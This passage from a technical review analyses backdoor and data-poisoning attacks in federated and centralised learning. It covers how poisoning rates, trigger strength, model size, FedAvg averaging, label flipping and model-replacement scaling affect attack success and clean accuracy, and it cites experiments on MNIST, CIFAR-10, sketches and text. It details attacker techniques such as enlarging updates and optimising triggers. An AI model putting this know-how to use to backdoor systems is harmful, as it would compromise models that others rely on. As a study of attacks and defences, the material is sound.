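Here $R_{\text{clean}}$ and $R_{\text{backdoor}}$ are the poisoned model's expected losses on clean and triggered inputs, $R_{\text{mix}}$ is its expected loss on the poisoned mixture it trained on, and $C$ is a constant. $T$ measures overlap as the probability that an ordinary input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average along the trigger's direction.

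With the other quantities fixed, raising $p$ from 1% to 50% only doubles the bound on clean loss but cuts the bound on backdoor loss to about a fiftieth. Raising $p$ from 50% to 99% multiplies the clean bound by about 50. Although these upper bounds don't predict the actual losses, they suggest that main-task accuracy changes little over most of the range and drops steeply near full poisoning.

If clean data don't vary at all along the trigger's direction, the overlap is zero. Then, at any fixed poisoning rate between 0 and 1, the clean loss shrinks with more data as fast as it would without an attack, assuming that learning from the poisoned mixture is about as easy as learning from clean data. The two losses can still differ by a constant factor, so a model trained on a limited dataset could lose a few points of accuracy.

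A formula in the proof connects the two limiting cases. Take an ordinary input $x$ of class 1, far from class 0, and let $\nu$ be the density of class 1, which measures how common inputs are around each point. The best possible classifier for the poisoned mixture gives $x$ the attacker's label when

$$p\,\nu(x-\eta) > (1-p)\,\nu(x)$$

Up to a shared factor, the left side is the density of poisoned samples around $x$ and the right side is the density of clean samples. If the trigger is undetectable, $\eta$ is zero, so $\nu(x-\eta)$ equals $\nu(x)$ and the answer flips at $p = 1/2$. If the trigger moves inputs far from all ordinary data, $\nu(x-\eta)$ is practically zero and the answer never flips.

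To illustrate what happens in between, suppose that class 1 follows a bell curve along the trigger's direction, and that this direction is at right angles to the difference between two well-separated classes. The formula then gives the following values of ASR and clean accuracy, both for inputs of class 1:

| Poisoned share | Trigger length 0 | 1 standard deviation | 4 standard deviations | 8 standard deviations |
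|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% / 100% | 0.0% / 100.0% | 80.3% / 99.9% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
| 10% | 0% / 100% | 4.5% / 99.7% | 92.7% / 99.5% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
| 50% | tie | 69.1% / 69.1% | 97.7% / 97.7% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
| 90% | 100% / 0% | 99.7% / 4.5% | 99.5% / 92.7% | 100.0% / 100.0% |

This classifier has unlimited capacity and unlimited data, but when the trigger is weak, it still loses nearly all its accuracy on class 1 as the poisoning rate rises. A downward-sloping trade-off curve is therefore not evidence of a capacity limit.

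Wang, Xian and colleagues also ran a sweep on MNIST that extends much further than the ones described earlier. Their trigger was a patch of 2 by 2 pixels in the lower-right corner:

| Poisoned share | Clean accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 41% |
| 1% | 98% | 92% |
| 5% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 98% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 94% | 100% |
| 95% | 91% | 100% |
| 99% | 42% | 100% |

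Clean accuracy, rounded to the nearest percentage point, did not change as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 50%. If the backdoor had taken over weights in proportion to its share of the data, accuracy should have started to fall well before the rate reached 90%.

In another experiment, the same researchers kept the poisoned share at 5% and changed only the brightness of the patch, on a scale from 0 to 255. With a ResNet, a common type of image network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82% at a brightness of 1 to 93% at 30, while backdoor accuracy rose from 51% to 99%. On MNIST, clean accuracy rose from 82% to 99%. The brighter patch produced both a stronger backdoor and a more accurate model, which is hard to explain if the two tasks compete for fixed capacity. The drop in clean accuracy with the faintest patch is larger than the simple calculation would suggest at 5% poison, so imperfect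 training probably contributed too.

### Smaller and larger models

A more direct test is to change the size of the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had suggested that spare capacity helps an attacker. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues tested this with federated training on versions of VGG-9, a nine-layer image network, with narrower and wider layers. The backdoor that labels Southwest Airlines planes as trucks was easier to insert into the wide network than the thin one.

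They repeated the comparison on classifying the sentiment of tweets, using an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. The backdoor made the model label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Different versions of the LSTM represented each word by 25, 50, 100 or 200 numbers, with hidden layers of the same size. The backdoor was easy to insert at sizes 100 and 200 but harder in the smaller models.

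The small models also did worse on the main task, so Wang and colleagues warn that choosing one as a defence means accepting lower accuracy. That loss comes from the model's size and would occur even without an attack. Testing whether the backdoor takes capacity from the main task would require comparing each model with an unpoisoned model of the same size, to see whether poisoning reduces accuracy more in the small models than in the large ones.

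The small LSTMs are also unlikely to have run out of storage. Wang and colleagues list a vocabulary of 135,071 words, which would give even the smallest model about 3.4 million weights in its word table alone, while the training data contained 200 backdoor tweets. A small model may instead take longer to learn the backdoor rule, or lose it more easily when honest clients' updates counteract it.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, varied model complexity in centralised training. They mostly used simple classifiers on two-class image problems and controlled complexity through regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the decision rule smooth. To see how quickly each classifier learns a backdoor, they gradually increased the weight of the poisoned samples:

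$$w^*(\beta) = \arg\min_w \left[ L_{\text{clean data}}(w) + \beta\, L_{\text{poisoned data}}(w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w) \right]$$

At $\beta = 0$ the poisoned samples have no effect on training, and at $\beta = 1$ they count as much as any others. $\Omega(w)$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its strength. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs against $\beta$. The faster the loss falls as $\beta$ increases, the more easily the classifier learns the backdoor.

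For flexible classifiers, the curve fell steeply even with little poison, while the loss on clean test data stayed almost constant. Strongly regularised classifiers learned the backdoor slowly. Between these extremes, Cinà and colleagues found a range of settings that gave high clean accuracy and low backdoor accuracy. For a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary, the best settings combined strong regularisation with a boundary that could bend only gently, which left the classifier flexible enough to learn the main task but not the backdoor.

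This range of settings shrank when the attacker used a larger or more visible trigger. Cinà and colleagues conclude that a larger poisoned fraction also shrinks it. Their plots of the range for different trigger strengths all use 10% poison, so their evidence for this is mainly the learning curves, which were steeper with more poison. A complexity limit that blocks a backdoor at 1% poison may therefore fail at 20%.

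As the linear classifiers learned the backdoor, their weights grew. In one example, the largest new weights were in the corner where the trigger was. The classifier had added a response to the trigger's pixels, much as a backdoor uses spare directions in Manoj and Blum's theory. More flexible classifiers learned the backdoor without much growth in their weights.

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, on photographs in ten classes. ResNet50 has more layers and more weights. An epoch is one pass over the training data:

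| Network | Epochs | Backdoor accuracy at 5% → 15% poison | Clean accuracy at 5% → 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 10 | 41.6% → 88.0% | 95.9% → 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | 50 | 52.6% → 88.9% | 97.4% → 97.2% |
| ResNet50 | 10 | 72.0% → 94.4% | 97.8% → 98.3% |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 80.7% → 95.1% | 98.8% → 98.9% |

Tripling the poisoning rate more than doubled backdoor accuracy in the first row, but main-task accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in every row. The larger network was better at both tasks. If the smaller network was short of capacity, the shortage weakened the backdoor but did not noticeably reduce main-task accuracy as the poisoning rate rose.

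Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a systematic comparison of triggers, trained 11,120 backdoored image models and 60 clean ones, again without federation. They started from pretrained networks and retrained only some of the layers. Averaged over the different triggers and repeated runs, clean accuracy changed as follows between 0% and 2% poison:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
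|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 85.17% → 84.40% | 21.73% → 20.89% |
| GoogLeNet | 92.54% → 92.18% | 70.07% → 69.79% |
| ResNet-152 | 96.88% → 96.56% | 83.96% → 81.90% |
| VGG-19 | 93.02% → 92.77% | 72.66% → 72.33% |

In most cases, main-task accuracy fell steadily as the poisoning rate rose, but usually by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, VGG-19 learned backdoors most readily and lost the least accuracy, while AlexNet learned them least readily and lost the most. Abad and colleagues attribute VGG-19's vulnerability to its large number of neurons, which lets it encode patterns from a very small part of the data.

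They don't think size alone explains AlexNet's resistance. When they retrained only its last layer, the attack success rate was close to zero, and it rose once they retrained the whole classifier at the end of the network. That classifier is very similar to VGG-19's, with three layers of 4,096 neurons each by their count. They suspect that the position of AlexNet's dropout layers, which randomly switch off neurons during training, plays a part. Comparisons between architectures are weak evidence about capacity because architectures differ in so many other ways.

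The largest loss in the table, 2.06 points for ResNet-152 on Tiny-ImageNet, is also hard to attribute to a backdoor using up capacity. On that dataset, triggers in the corners of the image mostly had an ASR near zero, and the average includes those failed attacks. The small size of the dataset's classes may matter more. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each, so a 2% poisoning rate adds about 2,000 wrongly labelled images to a target class with 500 correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, the same rate adds 1,000 to a class of 5,000.

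### Other reasons why accuracy falls

When an attacker replaces clean samples with poisoned ones, the model has less data for its main task. This loss can't explain much at a poisoning rate of 2%, because nearly all the clean images remain, but it matters a great deal at 99%. If Wang, Xian and colleagues used all 60,000 MNIST training images, only about 600 clean ones were left. Still, a classifier trained on 600 digits alone would normally do much better than 42%, so the huge majority of samples with the target label probably also did damage.

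In a federation, usually only the malicious clients run short of clean data. If one client in ten poisons all its data, the federation still has about 90% of its clean samples. The collapse that Xie and colleagues saw with fully poisoned batches also involved enlarged updates.

Conflicting labels explain the loss of main-task accuracy at low and moderate poisoning rates better than limited capacity does. They do the most harm when the model can barely detect the trigger, as in the brightness experiment. In a dataset with many classes, they may also leave the target class with a large number of mislabeled examples. A larger model helps only if it detects the trigger better.

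Training can also cause losses that the best possible model would avoid. In one small step of size $\epsilon$ on the mixed loss, the clean loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{clean}} \approx -\epsilon\left[(1-p)\,\lVert g_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2 + p\; g_{\text{clean}} \cdot g_{\text{backdoor}}\right]$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{backdoor}}$ are the gradients of the two losses. If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, their product is negative, and a large enough $p$ makes the clean loss rise. If they are at right angles, the backdoor has no first-order effect on the main task. A model with ample capacity can therefore still lose accuracy on the way to weights that fit both tasks, and it may never get there if training stops early or honest clients keep pulling it back.

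Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) base an attack on this idea of interference in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. They argue that ordinary triggers tie the backdoor too closely to the main task, so updates from honest clients weaken it. Their method, EDBA, keeps adjusting the trigger to maximize the difference between the model's outputs for triggered and clean versions of an image.

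In tests on Tiny-ImageNet with 5% to 25% of clients malicious, backdoor accuracy increased with the fraction of malicious clients, while clean accuracy remained stable. With 15% and 25% malicious clients, backdoor accuracy quickly approached 100%. The amount of poisoned data is uncertain because the paper lists 20 poisoned samples per batch of 64 for this dataset but describes an algorithm that poisons a tenth of each malicious client's data. If clients hold similar amounts of data and 25% are malicious, the poisoned share of the pooled data is 7.8% by the first figure and 2.5% by the second.

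The sweep is good evidence that a federated model can learn a strong backdoor without a visible loss on its main task, but weaker evidence that separating the tasks is the reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues optimise the difference between outputs and don't measure the angle between gradients. The malicious clients also train with a penalty that keeps their models close to the global one, which could protect clean accuracy whatever the trigger. Hao and colleagues found that optimised triggers can fool even unpoisoned models, so some of the measured success may not come from a learned backdoor.

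The same paper compares seven attacks without a defence, which helps to separate these explanations. A simple fixed-pattern attack failed, with 9.43% backdoor accuracy and 93.46% clean accuracy. The other six all exceeded 95% backdoor accuracy, but their clean accuracy ranged from 88.66% to 93.43%. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends on how the attacker trains the backdoor, not just on whether the model learns one. A3FL had the highest clean accuracy of the six, at 93.43%, slightly above EDBA's 93.18%. Its trigger is the kind that Wang, Wang and colleagues consider too closely tied to the main task, yet it reached 100% backdoor accuracy with clean accuracy only 0.03 points below that of the failed attack.

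## How averaging dilutes or accumulates the poison

In federated learning, the server averages poisoned models with models from clients whose data doesn't contain the trigger, whereas in centralised training the poisoned model is the final model. If malicious clients send updates of normal size, as they do in data poisoning, their effect on the shared model depends on their weight in the average and on whether their updates point in the same direction.

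Write $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ for the update of client $k$, the difference between the model it sends back and the one it received. Subtracting the old global model from both sides of the FedAvg formula gives

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, and moving the weights in some direction $v$ strengthens the backdoor. If one malicious client moves its weights one unit along $v$ and the other nine don't move theirs along $v$ at all, the global model moves 0.1 units along $v$. With three such malicious clients it moves 0.3 units, and with ten it moves the full unit.

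Malicious updates produce a smaller combined change when they point in different directions. If four malicious clients each send a one-unit update at right angles to the others, the global model moves 0.2 units, compared with 0.4 if all four updates point along $v$.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw this dilution with plain data poisoning. Averaging cancelled most of the poisoned model's contribution, and the global model soon lost the rest. The attack needed the server to select malicious participants often, and even then the backdoor grew very slowly. *FedGraph* found a similarly weak attack in language-model fine-tuning, where average ASR under FedAvg fell to around 10% with a single compromised client.

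The split-trigger attack of Xie and colleagues works only if the updates for the different pieces add up, so their direction matters. Dao and colleagues compared it with an attack in which every malicious client uses the whole trigger. Both attacks had 10% malicious clients and the same number of pixels in the complete trigger. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 37.8% for the split trigger and 58.2% for the whole one. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client holds one writer's work, it was 0.2% for the split trigger and 65.2% for the whole one.

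The server in these runs picked clients at random, so the clients holding different pieces of the trigger did not reliably train in the same round. When Dao and colleagues made them train together, as Xie and colleagues had done, the split trigger worked better.

### When the pooled share predicts the result

There is one case in which the number of malicious clients makes no difference at all. Suppose every client takes a single step of plain gradient descent on all its data, with the same learning rate $\eta$. Its update is then $-\eta \nabla L_k$, where $L_k$ is its average loss, and the server's average is

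$$w_{t+1} - w_t = -\eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \nabla L_k = -\eta \nabla L_{\text{pooled}}$$

The global model takes the same step it would take if all the data were in one place. This step depends on the pooled poisoned share $q$ just as a single client's step depends on its local rate $p$. The result is the same whether one client holds all the poisoned samples or ten clients hold a tenth each.

Perifanis and Pavlidis point out that this equality is exact only for one step with a shared learning rate. Clients normally take many steps per round. Let $b(p)$ be the distance that a client with local poisoning rate $p$ moves along the backdoor direction in one round. The total push on the global model is then

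$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, b(p_k)$$

If $b(p)$ is proportional to $p$, the sum again depends only on the pooled share. But a client that has already learned the backdoor has little backdoor loss left to reduce, so $b(p)$ probably levels off as $p$ rises. In that case, the same amount of poison has more effect when it is spread across more clients.

In an invented example, a client with 100% poison moves 1 unit and a client with 20% poison moves 0.8 units. Among ten equal clients, one fully poisoned client pushes the global model by 0.1 units, while five clients with 20% poison push it by 0.4, although the pooled share is 10% in both cases. The pooled share therefore predicts best when clients move only a little in each round, or when all malicious clients use the same local rate.

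Taking several local steps also gives large clients more influence than is proportional to their share of the data. A client with twice as many samples takes twice as many steps in each pass over its data, and FedAvg then gives its update twice the weight.

Lachnit and Karame use a simpler model, in which a fraction $\alpha$ of clients is malicious and the global update is $(1-\alpha)$ times the honest group's update plus $\alpha$ times the malicious group's. The number of clients doesn't appear in this formula, so they conclude that it has no direct effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, report that data poisoning becomes much weaker when more participants train in each round. Both statements can be true if the number of attackers in the round stays fixed, because adding honest clients then lowers $\alpha$, from 10% with one attacker among ten clients to 1% with one among 100.

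The weight $\alpha$ can affect how fast a backdoor grows, how strong it eventually becomes, or both. To see why, place the global model on a line from 0 (no backdoor) to 1 (complete backdoor), and call its position $s$. In each round, malicious clients cover a fraction $a$ of the distance from $s$ to 1, and honest clients go a fraction $h$ of the way back to 0. Averaging gives

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \alpha a (1-s_t) - (1-\alpha) h s_t$$

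which settles at

$$s^* = \frac{\alpha a}{\alpha a + (1-\alpha) h}$$

The table uses $a = 0.5$ and a model that starts at 0:

| Weight of malicious clients, $\alpha$ | Position after 10 rounds if honest clients don't push back ($h=0$) | Final position if they push back weakly ($h=0.05$) | Final position if they push back equally hard ($h=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
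| 50% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

If honest clients' updates don't counteract the backdoor at all, the model eventually reaches 1 for any $\alpha$ above zero, so dilution only delays the backdoor. If their updates counteract it as strongly as the attackers' updates promote it, the model never gets past $\alpha$. Real networks have millions of dimensions, but the distinction between delaying a backdoor and blocking it carries over to the experiments below.

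Lachnit and Karame kept 10% of clients malicious and raised the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5, which makes honest updates counteract the backdoor more strongly. The highest backdoor accuracy an attacker could reach fell by 4 points for A3FL and by 52 points for Chameleon, an attack designed to make backdoors last. Raising the honest clients' passes over their data from 2 to 20 lowered it by 13 points for A3FL and 62 for Chameleon. The malicious-client fraction was the same in all these runs, so predicting an attack's success also requires knowing the honest clients' training settings.

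### A backdoor among ten clients

In the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, all ten clients take part in every round and malicious clients send updates of normal size, so random selection and scaling don't affect the result. The model is a small image network already trained to classify the sketches with 97.5% accuracy. The clients train only its last layer, which has 12,810 of the network's 970,762 weights, and keep the rest (the backbone) frozen. Each client makes one pass over its data in each of 50 rounds, and malicious clients poison 20% of their samples.

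The frozen backbone makes the attack harder because the attacker can't train it to detect the white corner pattern. The backdoor works only if the pattern already changes the backbone's output in a way that the last layer can link to "donut". Perifanis and Pavlidis think this is why the backdoor grew slowly.

The earlier table for this experiment gave the ASR and clean accuracy. Comparing both with the run without an attack gives the price of the backdoor, measured as points of clean accuracy lost per point of ASR gained:

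| Pooled poisoned share | Poisoned samples, of 12,310 | ASR | Clean accuracy | ASR gained (points) | Accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy lost per point of ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.42% | 97.64% | – | – | – |
| 2.0% | 242 | 0.73% | 97.64% | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 6.8% | 843 | 21.87% | 97.34% | 21.45 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| 10.0% | 1,234 | 31.27% | 97.10% | 30.85 | 0.54 | 0.018 |
| 20.0% | 2,462 | 54.71% | 96.84% | 54.29 | 0.80 | 0.015 |

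When all ten clients were malicious, the model classified 2,443 more triggered sketches as donuts than the unattacked model did. It also made 40 more mistakes on ordinary sketches, or about one for every 61 extra backdoor successes.

The accuracy lost per point of backdoor success shows no clear trend as the poisoned share rises. The standard error of a single score here is about a quarter of a point, and an error of that size in the accuracy loss would put the 6.8% row anywhere between 0.002 and 0.026, so the small differences between the last three rows mean little. The accuracy loss is probably real at the higher shares. Accuracy in the unattacked run stayed between 97.60% and 97.74% in every round, so losses of 0.54 and 0.80 points are well outside the usual fluctuation.

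Dilution is clearest with a single malicious client, whose 242 poisoned samples made the model classify only 14 more of the 4,500 triggered sketches as donuts. At a pooled share of 2.0%, each percentage point of that share added less than a fifth of a point of ASR, compared with about three points from 6.8% upwards.

This jump likely occurs because the ASR counts only changed answers. A diluted backdoor may slightly raise the model's score for "donut" whenever the trigger is present, but the answer changes only when that score exceeds the correct class's score. The starting model was already very accurate, so the correct class probably led by a wide margin on most sketches.

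These runs can't establish whether the pooled share of poisoned data or the number of malicious clients matters more for the backdoor. Every malicious client poisoned 20% of its data, so the pooled share was always a fifth of the malicious clients' weight in the average. Separating the two effects would require comparing, for instance, one client that poisons 60% of its data with three clients of the same size that poison 20% each.

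Perifanis and Pavlidis drew a new set of malicious clients for each run, so the larger sets do not contain the smaller ones. Clients 4, 5 and 8 were malicious in one run and clients 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9 in another. Because the clients held different mixtures of classes, going from three to five malicious clients changed which sketches were poisoned as well as how many. Each setting was run only once, so the effect of the choice of clients cannot be measured.

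The runs also ended before the ASR levelled off. With all ten clients malicious, the ASR passed 50% only at round 38, and no run reached 80%. If honest clients' updates barely weaken this backdoor, as the next comparison suggests, runs with lower pooled shares may reach a similar ASR after more rounds. The table would then mainly show how far each backdoor had progressed by round 50.

Test accuracy may also understate the harm. About 80% of the 5,000 test sketches came from the starting model's training data, so the model probably classified them more confidently than it would new ones. The clients' own sketches were much harder, because Perifanis and Pavlidis had selected those on which the starting model had the highest loss, and its accuracy on them was 90.34%. Clean accuracy on such sketches might fall further under attack, but Perifanis and Pavlidis report it only for the easier test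 set.

### Why label flipping costs more accuracy

Perifanis and Pavlidis ran their label-flipping attack, which relabels circles as donuts, with the same sets of malicious clients. The rows below follow the share of all circles that had the wrong label:

| Circles relabelled, of 1,381 | Malicious clients | Their weight in FedAvg | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.60% | 97.62% |
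| 31 (2.2%) | 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 0.60% | 97.64% |
| 296 (21.4%) | 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 0.60% | 97.68% |
| 888 (64.3%) | 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 12.60% | 96.48% |
| 1,381 (100%) | 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.80% | 87.92% |

Five malicious clients had no measurable effect, even with half the weight in the average, because they held so few of the circles. The poisoning rate for label flipping is more usefully measured as a share of the circles, since only correctly labelled circles directly counteract the relabelled ones. The 888 relabelled circles make up just 7.2% of *all* training samples.

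The run with three malicious clients allows an unusually close comparison of the two attacks. The clients were the same, and they poisoned almost the same number of samples:

| Attack by clients 4, 5 and 8 | Poisoned samples | ASR gained (points) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered backdoor | 843 | 21.45 | 0.30 |
| Label flipping | 888 | 12.00 | 1.14 |

The backdoor gained almost twice as much ASR as label flipping and lost about a quarter as much accuracy. One reason for its higher ASR is that no honest client held a sketch with the trigger, so no honest data directly contradicted the poisoned labels. Honest clients did hold correctly labelled circles, which opposed label flipping in every round. In terms of the one-dimensional model, $h$ was probably much larger for label flipping.

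The ASR for label flipping was still rising at the end of this run, from 11.80% at round 40 to 12.60% at round 50. The test circles may also have been hard to flip, because 403 of the 500 were in the starting model's training data.

The difference in accuracy comes from how the two attacks overlap with the ordinary test set. Let $\pi$ be the share of test images that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. If the model previously classified these images correctly and nothing else changes, then

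$$\text{accuracy lost} = \pi \times \text{ASR gained}$$

Circles make up a tenth of the test set, so each point of ASR should lower accuracy by 0.1 points. With three malicious clients, the expected loss is 1.20 points and the observed loss was 1.14. The match is even closer with all ten clients malicious, so successful attacks account for practically all the lost accuracy.

For the corner pattern, $\pi$ is practically zero, because Perifanis and Pavlidis chose a shape that natural strokes were unlikely to match. Any loss of accuracy must therefore be a side effect of learning the backdoor. Accuracy fell by about 0.015 points per point of ASR, roughly a seventh of the rate for label flipping.

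The side effect on clean accuracy can also shrink with training. With all ten clients malicious, clean accuracy partly recovered after round 10, which Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute to the last layer learning to tell triggered sketches from clean ones. Under label flipping, clean accuracy cannot recover this way while the attack is still working.

But label flipping can also go unnoticed if the targeted inputs are rare. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) studied a backdoor that makes a model read the digit 7 as a 1, but only in the handwriting of selected people. With 30 selected writers out of 3,383, the targeted images make up less than 0.1% of the data, so misreading all of them would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Both kinds of attack can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so a small loss doesn't by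 itself show that the attacker used a trigger.

### Earlier estimates of how many attackers it takes

Early studies mostly varied the fraction of clients the attacker controlled. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used data poisoning as a baseline for their stronger attack, which enlarges the malicious update to cancel the effect of averaging. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning needed 20% of participants to match what the stronger attack achieved with 1%. In next-word prediction, data poisoning needed 2.5% of participants to reach an average backdoor accuracy of about 50%, while the stronger attack needed 0.01%.

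The 2.5% figure conflicts with the introduction to the same paper, which gives 400 malicious participants out of 80,000, or 0.5%, for data poisoning. In the experiment, which had 83,293 participants, 2.5% would be about 2,080 people. Depending on which figure is right, data poisoning needed 50 or 250 times as many participants as the stronger attack. Both figures support the conclusion that averaging greatly weakens ordinary poisoned updates, but neither is precise enough to use as a threshold.

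Part of the gap between 20% for images and 2.5% for words may come from the server's settings. In the word-prediction runs, the server replaced the global model with the average of the participants' models. In the CIFAR-10 runs, it moved the global model only a tenth of the way to that average in each round. The smaller step slows honest and malicious updates equally, but it leaves a backdoor less time to grow in a 100-round experiment. Dao and colleagues found that a fixed-pattern backdoor grew faster when the server took larger steps.

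The type of backdoor also mattered. The 20% figure is for backdoors based on a feature of the scene, such as green cars. Data poisoning failed completely when the backdoor was a pixel pattern with the target class "bird". Backdoor accuracy stayed at 10% because the measure counted real birds, which make up 10% of the dataset, as successes.

Sun and colleagues tested two malicious-client fractions, 3.3% and 0.33%, on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The server selected 30 clients per round, so these fractions meant one attacker in every round and one in every ten rounds. The backdoor worked much better at the higher fraction, and they concluded that attacks weaken once fewer than 1% of clients are malicious. The 1% boundary is rough because it lies between two tested values that differ tenfold.

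The attackers in these experiments also enlarged their updates, so we can learn little from these results about how averaging dilutes ordinary poisoned updates. With enlarged updates, the fraction of attackers mainly determines how often a malicious model nearly replaces the global one. The attack worked only slightly better when attackers appeared at fixed intervals than when the server picked clients at random.

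Sun and colleagues argued that an attacker needs many clients for reasonable success, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that less than 1% of participants could maintain a backdoor. Differences in the honest clients' data may explain much of this disagreement. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave all the images with the backdoor feature to the attacker, whereas Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled sevens from the targeted writers. As with label flipping, these samples pushed the model back towards the right answer. Targeting more writers made the attack harder, which Sun and colleagues attributed partly to these corrections and partly to the difficulty of fitting a more varied backdoor.

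Later papers did not settle on a standard fraction of malicious clients. Among the 15 attack papers that Lachnit and Karame reviewed, those with a fixed set of malicious clients assumed from 1% to 30%. Some of the others placed one attacker in every round or in every tenth round, so a single overall fraction is less informative for them.

These studies would not be directly comparable even if all their poisoning rates were converted to pooled shares. Dao and colleagues measured ASRs of 58.2% and 65.2% for a fixed pattern with a pooled share of only about 3%, if clients held similar amounts of data. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch experiment, a pooled share of 6.8% produced an ASR of 21.87%. Dao and colleagues trained the whole network and continued the attack for 300 rounds, while Perifanis and Pavlidis trained one layer for 50. Comparing pooled shares within one experiment can show how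 dilution changes the result, but a share that is harmless in one federation may be enough for a strong backdoor in another.

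## Enlarged updates, timing and forgetting

The pooled poisoned share can predict an attack's result only if clients send back their updates unchanged. If a client enlarges its update first, the same poisoned data has a much larger effect. Dao and colleagues ran a fixed-pattern attack with ordinary updates and got an ASR of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 65.2% on FEMNIST. When all the malicious clients instead took part in a single round and enlarged their updates, the ASR was 99.4% and 87.6%.

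### Replacing the global model

Let $x$ be the model that the attacker wants the server to end up with, and let $c$ be the weight of the attacker's update in the new global model. If the attacker multiplies its update by a factor $\gamma$, the global model becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + c\,\gamma\,(x - w_t) + \text{honest updates}$$

With $\gamma = 1/c$, the attacker's term moves the global model all the way to $x$. If the honest updates roughly cancel out, as they tend to once the model has nearly converged, the new global model is almost exactly $x$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. In their CIFAR-10 runs, ten clients took part in each round and the server moved the global model a tenth of the way to the average of their models, so $c$ was 1/100 and the attacker multiplied its update by 100.

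One malicious participant in a single round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting main-task accuracy. Data poisoning failed to introduce the backdoor under the same conditions. This explains how 1% of participants could match a data-poisoning attack by 20% of participants. If one client in 100 poisons 31% of its data, about 0.3% of the pooled data is poisoned, whether the client multiplies its update by 1 or by 100.

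A backdoor can succeed without fully replacing the global model. In next-word prediction, where enlarging the update by a factor of 100 also cancelled the averaging, backdoor accuracy was already high at smaller factors, and larger factors didn't break the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also inserted ten backdoors at once. Each reached at least 90% accuracy immediately, while main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%, but the attacker's update became larger with each added backdoor.

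These results depend on $x$ being good at the main task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave their attackers a lower learning rate than honest clients used, which kept $x$ close to the current global model. For next-word prediction, the attacker also trained only on the last word of the trigger sentence, so most of what the model had learned stayed intact.

### When enlargement lowers accuracy

Xie and colleagues varied the factor for their split-trigger attack. On CIFAR-10, the ASR passed 90% and then barely changed once the factor exceeded 40, although larger factors made the backdoor last longer. Clean accuracy in the attack round declined with larger factors on all three image datasets but not on the loan records. It dropped most on Tiny-ImageNet, to 2.75% at a factor of 110, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among the dataset's 200 classes.

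Xie and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to model complexity, arguing that scaling disturbs more weights in a complex network. But the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of model complexity, because local training also differed between the datasets. Malicious clients poisoned 20 of 64 samples on Tiny-ImageNet and only 5 of 64 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, they made ten training passes while honest clients made two, and both used the same learning rate. On CIFAR-10, malicious clients made six passes at half the honest clients' learning rate.

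With their server settings, a factor of 110 makes $c\gamma$ equal to 1.1, which puts the global model only slightly beyond the attacker's own. The accuracy of 2.75% therefore suggests that the attackers' local models were very inaccurate before they were scaled. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that even honest clients' models tend to overfit their small datasets, and that averaging balances this out. Model replacement cancels the averaging, so a client with no poisoned data could damage the main task by enlarging its update a hundredfold.

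A large factor and a high local poisoning rate make each other's effects worse. Write $d = x - w_t$ for the attacker's update before enlargement. If the global model is near a minimum of the clean loss and the honest updates cancel, the clean loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{clean}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(c\gamma)^2\; d^{\top} H\, d$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the clean loss curves around that minimum. The damage grows with the square of the factor. When $c$ is 1/100, an update of ordinary size does about one ten-thousandth of the damage of a full replacement, so averaging hides even a badly trained local model.

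The local poisoning rate affects the damage through $d$. If a higher rate doubles the length of $d$ without changing its direction, the damage quadruples, and if the factor also doubles, the damage becomes sixteen times as large. The approximation holds only for small changes, so it can't predict the collapse on Tiny-ImageNet, but it explains why fully poisoned batches were so destructive when Xie and colleagues combined them with a large factor.

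Several attackers can cause the same problem together. Xie and colleagues used four malicious clients, one for each piece of the trigger, and enlarged each client's update enough to nearly replace the global model by itself. When all four submitted in the same round, the global model moved by the sum of their changes. Main-task accuracy collapsed, and the attack performed poorly on every dataset.

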